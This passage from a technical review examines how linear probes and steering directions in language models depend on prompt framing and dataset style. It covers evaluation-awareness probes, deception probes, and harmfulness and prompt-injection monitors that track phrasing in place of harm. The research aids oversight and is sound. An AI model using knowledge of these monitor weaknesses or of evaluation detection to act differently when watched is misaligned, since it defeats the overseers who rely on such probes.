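| 10 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Five framings per arm require ten texts. Combining them into 25 pairs does not change the average, because the mean of all the differences $E_i - D_j$ equals the mean of the $E_i$ minus the mean of the $D_j$.

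The calculation assumes that new framings would resemble the twelve Noël tested. One person wrote all twelve, and framings by other people might have less in common. Averaging also keeps anything that all the test framings share. If they all sound more ominous than the ordinary-use framings, the average will include that ominous tone, and adding more framings of the same sort won't remove it.

A recent example is the probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which is built from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task and match in style, length and topic, so the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features, according to the paper. Matching rules out many differences between the arms, but two matched contrast sets can still give quite different directions. By the formula above, two such probes would have a cosine of 0.86 if each used 16 different framings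 per arm, and 0.28 if each repeated a single framing 16 times.

### Deception probes and other steering vectors

Wording also has a large effect for other concepts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to tell whether the model was reading a fact under an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. The researchers varied the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC, and the facts for 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

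Some of that variance is probably due to meaning, not wording, because Natarajan and colleagues wrote many of their instructions to target particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The same could be true of Noël's framings. A leaderboard and a session under human supervision are both tests, but a model might reasonably represent them differently because they are different situations. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade text, treats a reworded prompt as a different instrument if the rewording changes what the researcher is trying to measure. This criterion is hard to apply to evaluation awareness because nobody has settled which situations count as one concept.

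Different types of contrast prompt can produce dissimilar directions that still have similar effects on behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama 2 7B with 36 datasets, each about one behaviour. It compared seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a filled-in answer. Cosine similarities between the resulting directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, partly because the activation was read before the answer for some types and after it for others. Directions from all seven types still moved the model's answers the intended way on average, and no type was clearly the best. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt also tended to be easy to steer with the others.

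The agreement was weaker for individual test prompts. For some pairs of contrast prompt types, the correlation was even negative, so test prompts that responded well to one direction tended to respond badly to the other. The wording might therefore matter a lot for a particular prompt, even though it made little difference to the average effect.

### A trend that changes sign

Researchers also use these directions to give each model a score. For evaluation awareness, they usually take 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. They compute the direction's AUROC at every layer and report the largest distance from 0.5 as the score. A score of 0.2 means that the AUROC at the best layer was 0.7 or 0.3.

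Two studies compared such scores across models and disagreed on whether larger models score higher. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models scored higher. Manek tested 11 models and found no such pattern. In the Gemma 2 family, for example, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.586 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

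Noël could make the score rise or fall with model size across the same four Qwen2.5 models by changing the pair of framings. Over the 36 pairs, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and it was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The three pairs in the table all use the test framing about human supervisors.

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
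|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A correlation across four models can easily arise by chance, so it must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. All six test framings gave both positive and negative trends, depending on what each was paired with, but Noël calculates that this would happen 83% of the time if the signs were decided by coin toss.

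The better evidence comes from splitting the scoring prompts into halves and computing each framing pair's trend on each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set of prompts. So a framing pair has a stable trend across these four models, but this doesn't test whether it would have the same trend across four other model sizes.

Noël later repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. Both positive and negative trends appeared again, but 67% were positive for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2. A researcher who tested those families with only one framing pair would usually report that larger models score higher.

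### Did the design manufacture the variance?

Noël argues that the experiment only reproduces the variety already present in the field, because both published correlations fall inside the range from the 36 pairs. This is a reply to the objection that anyone can get widely varying results by writing widely varying framings.

This reply is weak because the correlations for the 36 pairs cover nearly the whole possible range, from −1 to 1, so almost any published value would have fallen within them. The two studies also seem to have used the same contrast prompts, since Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek each describe a set of 203 items and follow the same earlier method. Their disagreement therefore more likely comes from the models they tested or how they processed the activations than from the framing, which is Noël's explanation.

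Processing details can have a large effect on scores. Noël wrote 12 implementations that all fitted the published description of the method. They differed in details such as which layers they included, which tokens they dropped and how the prompt file stored its line endings. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other factor.

A better answer to the objection is that the framings in the table are ordinary. Any of them would be unsurprising in a paper, and the method includes no rule for choosing among them. The exact percentages depend on the twelve texts, as Noël acknowledges, because the framings were designed rather than sampled from what researchers write.

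### Generalizability theory

Noël used generalizability theory to measure how much the scores depend on the framing. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book, and researchers in educational testing use it widely. It extends random effects from testing hypotheses to judging measurements. The researcher lists the conditions that could have been different, estimates how much each contributes to the variance, and calculates how many of each a reliable measurement needs.

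Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the example of a writing test in which people answer essay questions and raters mark the essays. In Brennan's invented data, the variance between people is 0.25. A further 0.15 comes from people doing better on some questions than on others, 0.04 from raters ranking people differently, and 0.12 from everything else that affects the ranking. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance between people's observed scores that reflects real differences between them. With one question and one rater it is

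$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.12} = 0.45.$$

With three questions and two raters, the errors partly average out and the coefficient rises to 0.74.

A question that is equally hard for everyone doesn't lower this coefficient, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. But its difficulty does matter if the examiner wants to know whether someone has reached a fixed standard. A second coefficient, Φ, is used for that purpose. It also counts differences in difficulty as error, and is 0.68 in the example.

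If the examiner cares only about these three questions, differences between questions no longer count as error, and the generalizability coefficient rises to 0.88. In Clark's terms, the questions are now a fixed effect rather than a random one, so the result from the same data applies only to them.

In Noël's experiment the models take the place of the people, and the framings and scoring items take the place of the questions and raters. With $k$ framing pairs and $n$ blocks of items, the coefficient is

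$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mf}^2/k + \sigma_{mi}^2/n + \sigma_{\text{res}}^2/(kn)}.$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mf}^2$ measures how much the models' relative scores change with the framing pair, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ measures how much they change with the items, and $\sigma_{\text{res}}^2$ is the remaining variance.

The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. For the usual design, with one framing pair and one sample of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Adding unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited framing pairs would raise it to 0.541, because the model-by-framing variance ($\sigma_{mf}^2$) was 13.4 times as large as the model-by-item variance ($\sigma_{mi}^2$).

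The models' ranking therefore depends mostly on the framing. Noël also found that the 36 pairs can't be treated as independent framings, because they reuse the same 12 texts. Treating them as independent more than doubles the coefficient for the full design, which should be 0.257.

### How many framings a comparison needs

A common standard for reliability is a coefficient of 0.80, and Noël reports that no number of framings reaches it with the variance measured on the four Qwen2.5 models. The limit of 0.541 assumes that the scoring items stay at four blocks, however. The reported ratios imply that $\sigma_{mi}^2$ is about 3.4 times $\sigma_m^2$, and with unlimited framings and four blocks the formula gives

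$$\frac{1}{1 + 3.4/4} = 0.54.$$

With one block the limit would be 0.23, and with sixteen it would be 0.82. A researcher could therefore reach 0.80 by adding both framings and items, but by the same ratios would need about 180 framing pairs even with unlimited items.

Noël's more optimistic estimate is nine framing pairs. It assumes a spread of 0.102 between models, as the published scores imply, but the spread was only 0.023 after averaging over framings. Analyzing the two arms separately gives an estimate of 56 test framings. For OLMo-2, whose models differed more, the estimate from the measured variances is ten framing pairs.

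These estimates vary so much because a low coefficient can have two causes. The measurement may be poor, or the models may differ so little in the property that ranking them would be hard even with a good measurement. Differences between models accounted for 13.1% of the variance in OLMo-2 and 3.2% in Qwen3, and the coefficients for a single framing pair were 0.263 and 0.067. The coefficients for all three families are well below 0.80, but only the one for Qwen2.5 is close to zero.

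The main coefficients also come from only four models, and Kishore shows with simulated data that such estimates are imprecise. In that simulation, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The figure of 0.018 is therefore a rough indication at best. The cosines are more reliable because they come from ten models and don't depend on ranking them.

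Someone who wants to monitor a single model needs to know whether other prompts would have produced a different direction, and whether the direction they extracted picks out the right cases. The ranking doesn't matter much to them.

### Word counts do as well as activations

A high score could also come from an easy test. Noël trained a classifier only on which words each prompt contained, without any model's activations. It separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The test prompts are multiple-choice questions, so words such as "choices" identify them, while the ordinary prompts contain words such as "write" and "message".

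The same kind of word classifier also reached 0.993 on Arditi and colleagues' harmful and harmless prompts. Prompt length alone scored 0.799 on those prompts and 0.595 on the evaluation prompts. A direction that tracked style or format could therefore score well on either set. The word classifier had the advantage of training on the labels it was predicting, so these numbers don't show that it is better than a probe.

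*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested whether a probe trained to separate benchmark questions from casual user requests in Llama 3.1 8B was detecting the format of a prompt or its purpose. Another model rewrote user requests as benchmark questions, without saying that they were part of a test. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts, so it had learned to detect format almost entirely rather than purpose.

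A new probe trained on all four combinations of format and purpose labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests. Devbunova concludes that it had learned the underlying concept. But the conversational test prompts all came from one dataset and the user requests from another, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources instead.

### Control directions with shuffled labels

A score of 0.2 means little without a random direction's score to compare it with. A random direction will usually score above zero, because the researcher takes the best of 24 to 36 layers and counts AUROCs below 0.5 as well as above it. Even at a single layer, a random direction separated test prompts from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of about 0.60, because the two sets differ along so many dimensions.

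Noël first corrected for the choice of layer. This lowered the correlation between score and model size in Chaudhary and colleagues' data only from +0.600 to +0.561, so their finding that larger models score higher still holds after this correction. A stricter check has not been done because it would require rerunning all 15 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

Manek's claim that the best layer changes with model size held up less well. Resampling the items shifted the best layer by a median of 26% of the model's depth, and by as much as 83%. AUROC is nearly the same across many layers, so small changes in the items determine which layer scores highest.

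The stricter check keeps everything about the method except the meaning of the labels. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the activations of the two prompts in pair $i$. A control direction swaps them at random,

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i),$$

with each $s_i$ equal to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. Noël applied this to Manek's prompts on the four Qwen2.5 models, formatting the prompts in two ways because the released code contained both. The controls scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190 and the controls averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. No model was clearly above its controls in both formats.

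These controls may still contain some of the concept. If every pair differed in the same way, random swaps could only shorten or reverse the direction, and neither change affects the score. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured the overlap for a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A quarter of the controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. The paper shows that the overlap depends on how closely the pairs agree with their average, and that adding more pairs doesn't automatically reduce it.

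For Manek's prompts, the controls should overlap little with the full direction, since a single item has a cosine of 0.138 with it, so the high control scores there are a real problem. For Noël's framings, the single-item cosine is 0.9925. Swapping labels within those pairs would leave the direction almost unchanged, so we would learn very little from a comparison with such controls.

The check is inconclusive for refusal for another reason. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, including refusal, only three directions clearly outperformed their controls. But the refusal directions already had AUROCs near 1.0, so they had little room to outperform the controls. This result is a reason to distrust a high AUROC on AdvBench and Alpaca, but it doesn't establish whether the refusal direction contains information about harm.

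Steering is a harder test for a meaningless direction to pass. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the real directions moved behaviour the intended way by 0.124 on average, while directions built from shuffled labels had an average effect near zero. That near-zero average is weak evidence, because every random assignment of labels is as likely as its reverse and their effects tend to cancel. Luo and colleagues therefore compared individual controls with the real direction, adjusting the strength of each direction so that all disturbed unrelated text equally. None of 320 random directions changed the model's answers as much as the real one. Four of the 320 directions built from swapped labels changed them at least as much, and all four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the real direction.

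A direction unrelated to the concept can therefore score well as a classifier, but in this experiment only directions close to the real one steered as strongly as it did. The audit covers one behaviour at one layer of Qwen3-14B. If refusal works the same way, high control scores are a much bigger problem for a harmfulness monitor than for Arditi and colleagues' claim that their direction controls refusal, because they chose that direction for its effect on behaviour.

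## What does a direction pick up when harmful and harmless prompts also differ in style?

AdvBench and Alpaca prompts differ in harmfulness, but also in author, length and phrasing. A refusal direction computed from them includes all these differences. A little algebra shows how much each difference contributes and why collecting more prompts doesn't remove its contribution.

### How a difference in style gets into the direction

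Suppose that harm adds a fixed vector $c$ to a prompt's activation, and that some feature of style, such as a role-play story around the request, adds another fixed vector $s$. Then

$$h(p) = m + y\,c + x\,s + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, $x$ is 1 for a role-play prompt and 0 for a plain one, $m$ is common to all prompts, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is peculiar to this one. Averaging each arm and subtracting gives

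$$d = c + (\bar{x}_H - \bar{x}_B)\,s + (\bar{\varepsilon}_H - \bar{\varepsilon}_B),$$

where $\bar{x}_H$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the shares of role-play prompts in the harmful and harmless arms. Every other feature of style adds a term like the middle one.

The last term is noise, and it becomes about ten times smaller when each arm has a hundred times as many prompts. Adding prompts from the same sources doesn't shrink the middle term, because the new prompts have the same mix of styles as the old ones.

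Suppose 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones use role-play, so the gap in style is 0.9. If $c = (2, 0)$, $s = (0, 3)$, $m = (0, 0)$ and there is no noise, the direction is $d = (2, 2.7)$. The midpoint of the two means scores 6.05.

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Label at a threshold of 6.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | (0, 0) | 0 | harmless |
| Harmful, plain | (2, 0) | 4 | harmless (wrong) |
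| Harmless, role-play | (0, 3) | 8.1 | harmful (wrong) |
| Harmful, role-play | (2, 3) | 12.1 | harmful |

This direction classifies 95% of new prompts from the same sources correctly. It would classify 50% correctly if the harmful and harmless sets each contained the two styles in equal numbers, and 5% if the link between style and harm were reversed. Harm raises the score, but style raises it about twice as much, so style determines the classification in every case.

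A trained probe can do better, since training can set the weight on the second number to zero. But only prompts that break the pattern push the weight toward zero, and in this example they are one in twenty. If a style appears only in harmful prompts or only in harmless ones, no prompts with that style break the pattern.

### Probes that recognise a dataset

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (September 2025) tested whether probes trained on the usual prompt collections detect harm. They used seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and recorded the last layer's activation at each prompt's last token. The probes were support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. For each probe, they combined a malicious dataset with a harmless one, taking at most 500 prompts from each.

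The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same two datasets. The table gives the percentage they classified correctly in datasets they were not trained on, as a range over the seven models. The harmless training prompts always came from Alpaca. Dolly is another collection of harmless everyday prompts.

| Malicious training prompts | Held-out, same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
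|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

Each unseen dataset contains only one kind of prompt, so a misplaced threshold could produce poor accuracy even if the probe ranked prompts well. An AUROC would have settled this, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracy. The threshold probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because in four of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than harmful AdvBench ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, it flagged 5.4% of Dolly prompts and 0.4% of AdvBench prompts.

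In the first of their three follow-up studies, they tested how much of the original accuracy requires a language model. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases and no activations, on the same pairs of datasets. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Words and short phrases are therefore enough to tell the datasets apart, but the probes could be using something else.

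In the second study, Wang and colleagues tested the probes directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each malicious prompt with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should have classified the rewrites as harmless. Across three models and four malicious datasets, the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them.

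In the third study, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites. The probes in this table used Alpaca for the harmless prompts. The correct label is "malicious" in the first column of numbers and "harmless" in the other two.

| Model | Source | Original | Harmless rewrite | Paraphrase of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
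| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

With Llama and AdvBench, the phrasing of the prompts affected the probe much more than the harmful words did. Removing the harmful words lowered the share of prompts that the probe flagged from 99.5% to 79.4%, and then changing the phrasing lowered it to 4.0%.

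The study did not paraphrase the original harmful prompts in the same way, which would have been a useful comparison. If the probes had stopped flagging those too, they would have been responding almost entirely to phrasing. The rewrites are also oddly worded, because the instructions were to use harmless words that resemble the harmful ones, with "lauder clothes" given as a replacement for "launder money". Paraphrasing may also have made the prompts more similar to Alpaca's, because an earlier OpenAI model wrote most of Alpaca's instructions.

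Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but these prompts are easy to classify by their words alone, so asking about the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

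### Were the probes detecting questions?

ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would do very well on its training sources but miss nearly all of AdvBench. This would explain the worst results in the first table even if the probe had learned nothing about harm.

Whether a prompt is a question or an instruction doesn't explain all the results. Dolly contains many ordinary questions, such as how hardwood differs from softwood, yet the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions classified 89% to 95% of Dolly as harmless. In the paraphrasing study, both sets of prompts were already mostly instructions, and the researchers told GPT-4o to keep instructions as instructions. Accuracy still recovered, so those probes must have been tracking something narrower, such as how AdvBench words its instructions.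 The simplest explanation for all the results is that each probe detects the malicious dataset it was trained on and classifies most other text as harmless.

Moving the probes from the last layer to the middle would not have fixed their poor detection, even though a model's last layers mostly prepare its prediction of the next token. Wang and colleagues repeated the test at the first and middle layers of three models, training on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca. Probes on the middle layer detected 32% to 46% of AdvBench, and those on the last layer detected 34% to 43%.

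At the first layer, an activation contains little beyond the token itself, but the probes still classified 94% to 98% of held-out prompts correctly. A very shallow cue must therefore separate these two datasets. If the activations came from the last token of the prompt itself, the final punctuation mark could be enough.

They didn't vary which token they read, which can matter. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B without HarmBench and then tested them on it. Accuracy was 43% at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the last token of the template. The text that follows the user's message can matter too. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended a short instruction to classify the message and read the activation at the end of it. The instruction raised AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points on average. It worked about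 as well when the two classes were called "A" and "B" as when they were called "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin therefore claim only that the probe transfers better, not that it measures harmfulness itself.

### False alarms on XSTest

XSTest is a set of prompts for finding models that refuse too much. Many of its 250 safe prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Its 200 unsafe prompts use the same words, as in a question about how to kill a person. A classifier that reacts to the word "kill" will treat both questions alike.

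Wang and colleagues' probes falsely flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts. This is far too many for a monitor, and it fits their conclusion that the probes react to trigger words as well as to phrasing. But they didn't report how often the same probes flagged the unsafe half. A probe that flags 60% of the safe prompts contains some information about harm if it flags 95% of the unsafe ones, but none if it flags 60% of those too.

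In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on both the safe and unsafe halves. For each test, Tsatsos held out a whole type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterparts, so the probe had never seen those alarming words used that way. Across four models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. So when the words don't give away the label, activations contain a good deal of information that simple text features lack.

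Part of that advantage was specific to XSTest. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to OR-Bench, a larger collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, their AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so measuring false alarms only on Alpaca would have made the probes look more reliable than they were on OR-Bench.

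Thresholds transferred worse than rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

### Adding more sources

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one malicious source and one harmless source, which is the worst case in the algebra above. With more sources of each kind, the peculiarities of individual sources partly cancel. Fomin used 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, repeatedly training probes on 17 and testing on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which tests on new prompts from the same datasets, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

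An AUROC of 0.912 is much better than Wang and colleagues' results would suggest, although the measures and the attacks differ. A likely cause of the remaining drop is that eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the label right by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. However, accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets containing both kinds of prompt, so the single-label datasets cannot be the only cause.

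The most direct evidence that the training prompts are at fault comes from changing only those prompts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in the documents and tool outputs that an AI agent reads. Text lengths and position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced false alarms on such look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16% in applications included in that data.

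### Reversing the link between style and harm

In the studies so far, the malicious and harmless datasets differ in many ways at once, so nobody can tell which difference the probe used. Karlekar and colleagues controlled one difference, style, by drawing on WildJailbreak, which has harmful and harmless prompts in both plain and adversarial styles (adversarial prompts use role-play, hypothetical scenarios or disguised wording). This let them choose exactly how strongly style correlated with harm. Of their 500 training prompts, 95% were either harmful and adversarial or harmless and plain, and about 25 broke this pattern.

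They then tested on sets of 150 prompts that kept, removed or reversed this link between style and harmfulness. A classifier using only style would classify 95%, 50% and 5% of the prompts correctly, respectively. On Gemma-2B, the difference-in-means direction classified 94.7%, 69.3% and 44.0% correctly.

These numbers also show how the direction does on each kind of prompt. Let $A$ be its accuracy on prompts that follow the training pattern and $B$ its accuracy on those that break it. Then

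$$0.95A + 0.05B = 94.7, \qquad 0.05A + 0.95B = 44.0,$$

which gives $A = 97.5$ and $B = 41.2$. The average of the two is 69.3, exactly the score for the set without the link. When style and harm disagree, the direction follows style about 59% of the time. It does contain information about harm, or $B$ would be close to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation gives a $B$ of 19% to 20% at the two layers that the researchers tested, so there the direction is mostly one of style.

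Karlekar and colleagues also tested the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues released for Gemma-2B. It scored 50.0%, 49.3% and 50.0%. Random guessing would rarely score so close to 50% each time, so a misplaced threshold is the most likely explanation for these scores and for the 50.0% on WildGuard.

### Why a confounded direction can still steer

The difference-in-means direction steered Gemma well in all three sets. The ratios comparing a fitting opening with its opposite were 0.007, 0.012 and 0.044, where anything below 1 is a success. When steered on the set without the link, Gemma refused all the harmless prompts and answered 70% of the plain harmful ones.

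The toy example suggests why a direction can work for steering refusal but fail at classifying prompts. Adding $d = (2, 2.7)$ to the activation of a plain harmless prompt, (0, 0), adds the full contribution of harm, which is 2 in the first number. If the model's decision to refuse depends only on the first number, the 2.7 in the second has no effect on it. But the 2.7 badly distorts a classification score, because the score counts both numbers whether or not the model uses them.

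This may explain the Gemma results, but it isn't a general rule. In Qwen, the ratios were 0.78 and 0.43 with the link kept and 3.45 and 2.20 with it reversed, so steering failed once the mix of prompts changed. Even with the direction added, Qwen refused few harmless prompts, at most 12% in the set without the link.

The extra part of a direction can also affect behaviour separately, and research on social bias shows how this effect can be mistaken for success. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied steering on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups in which one answer option is always that the matter cannot be determined. They computed a direction from stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers and removed it from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. BBQ's main bias score improved in all 11 categories. But that score is the model's preference for stereotypes multiplied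 by how often it gives an answer other than "cannot be determined", so it also improves if the model chooses that option more often.

Most of the improvement in this case came from the model giving non-committal answers more often. On 1,500 questions whose context made the answer clear, 20.8% of answers changed to "unknown", which was wrong. The direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with a direction for giving non-committal answers, but averaged only −0.016 with one built to change the model's preference. The effect depends on the model and the settings. It did not appear in Llama-3.2-3B, and changes in how often the model answered explained more than half of the improvement in only 17% of the 99 configurations.

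### Invariance penalties

Machine-learning researchers have a standard remedy for unreliable cues. They divide the training data into environments, such as hospitals or countries, and penalise a classifier for behaving differently from one to the next. A cue that works only in some environments then costs more than it gains. Karlekar and colleagues tried three such penalties, with the plain and adversarial styles as the environments. If $L_z$ is the average loss in environment $z$, the penalties are roughly these:

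- V-REx penalises the variance of $L_z$ across environments.
- IRM penalises an environment if multiplying all the classifier's scores there by some constant would lower $L_z$.
- GroupDRO puts extra weight on the environment with the highest loss.

None of the penalties helped much. With the link reversed, ordinary logistic regression classified 46.5% of the prompts correctly on Gemma, and the penalised versions classified 47.0% to 47.5% correctly.

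A short calculation shows that they had little to work with. Assume equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and take a classifier that looks only at style and gives every adversarial prompt a 95% chance of being harmful and every plain one a 5% chance. It is right about 95% of the adversarial prompts and 95% of the plain ones, so its loss is the same in both environments:

$$L_z = -0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.20.$$

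The pure style classifier satisfies all three penalties because style was equally reliable in both environments. The variance between environments is zero, neither environment is worse than the other, and rescaling the scores would not help in either. Such penalties can remove a cue only if its reliability differs between environments.

Fomin used whole datasets as environments. The quirks of these datasets do differ in reliability, but similar remedies failed to close the gap there too. Fomin tried reweighting the samples, adversarial training and projecting out the directions that identify datasets.

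### CARE

Karlekar and colleagues' own method is called CARE, for Context-Aided Representation Extraction. It fits one direction $w_0$ that all environments share, plus a residual $r_z$ for each environment, perpendicular to $w_0$. Each has length 1. The prediction for a prompt from environment $z$ is

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w_0 \cdot h + r_z \cdot h + b).$$

The shared direction can also classify by itself, which is necessary when the style of a new prompt is unknown. To find the directions, CARE minimises

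$$L = \lambda_1 \big\langle \ell(w_0 \cdot h + r_z \cdot h + b,\; y) \big\rangle + \lambda_2 \big\langle \ell(r_z \cdot h,\; y) \big\rangle + \lambda_3\,\Omega.$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classifier loss, which is large for confident mistakes, and the angle brackets denote an average that weights each environment equally. The first term trains the shared direction and the residual to predict the label together. The second trains each residual to predict it alone, so that the residuals contain something useful. The last is an optional invariance penalty on the shared direction. The researchers chose the weights $\lambda$ using validation prompts that followed the training pattern, without looking at the reversed sets.

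Each residual is meant to absorb what is specific to its environment. Nearly all adversarial prompts in the training set are harmful, and the adversarial residual can absorb this link between style and harm. The shared direction can then capture what separates harmful from harmless prompts within a style.

With the link kept, all the methods scored between 91% and 97%. The table shows accuracy with the link reversed.

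| Method | Gemma-2B | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 44.0 | 24.0 | 22.7 |
| Logistic regression | 46.5 | 33.6 | 37.2 |
| Best single direction with an invariance penalty | 47.5 | 33.2 | 40.8 |
| CARE, shared direction only | 81.5 | 44.5 | 51.5 |
| CARE, shared direction and residual | 43.4 | 42.0 | 47.3 |

On Gemma, the shared direction gains 37 points over the difference in means and loses less than 4 points when the link is kept (91.0% against 94.7%). It also does best on WildGuard, at 79.7% compared with 66.5% for the next-best method. It steers slightly better than the difference in means there too, with a ratio of 0.011 compared with 0.018.

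On Qwen, the shared direction still beats the other methods, but its scores of 44.5% and 51.5% are no better than chance. Its advantage on WildGuard was also only about 3 points. It also failed to steer Qwen when the link was reversed, with ratios of 9.10 and 2.76. A developer couldn't have known this beforehand, because the validation data followed the training pattern, and on that data CARE would have seemed to work equally well on both models.

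It is also unclear why CARE works when it does. For refusal on Gemma, validation selected the version with only the first term of the loss, so invariance penalties did not contribute to the improvement there. An experiment on a different concept, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, raises a larger doubt. Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped some of the environment labels to test how errors affect CARE. Once half are flipped, the labels contain no information about the environment. Yet with half flipped and the link reversed, the shared direction still classified 75.0% of sentences correctly in Ministral-3B, compared with 77.6% with the true labels, and in GPT-2 its accuracy rose from 83.5% to 88.0%.

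If random labels work as well as real ones, most of the gain in that task must come from something other than knowing the environments. It could come from fixing the length of the directions, or from fitting two of them together. The researchers instead present the result as robustness to noisy labels. A baseline that had the same form as CARE but fitted the shared direction before the residuals gained nothing on Gemma. Repeating the random-label experiment on refusal would show whether the styles matter there.

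### A spurious cue or a different encoding?

In the algebra at the start, we assumed that harm adds the same vector $c$ in every style. If the vector varies with style, a direction can fail on a new style even when the contrast set contains no spurious cue.

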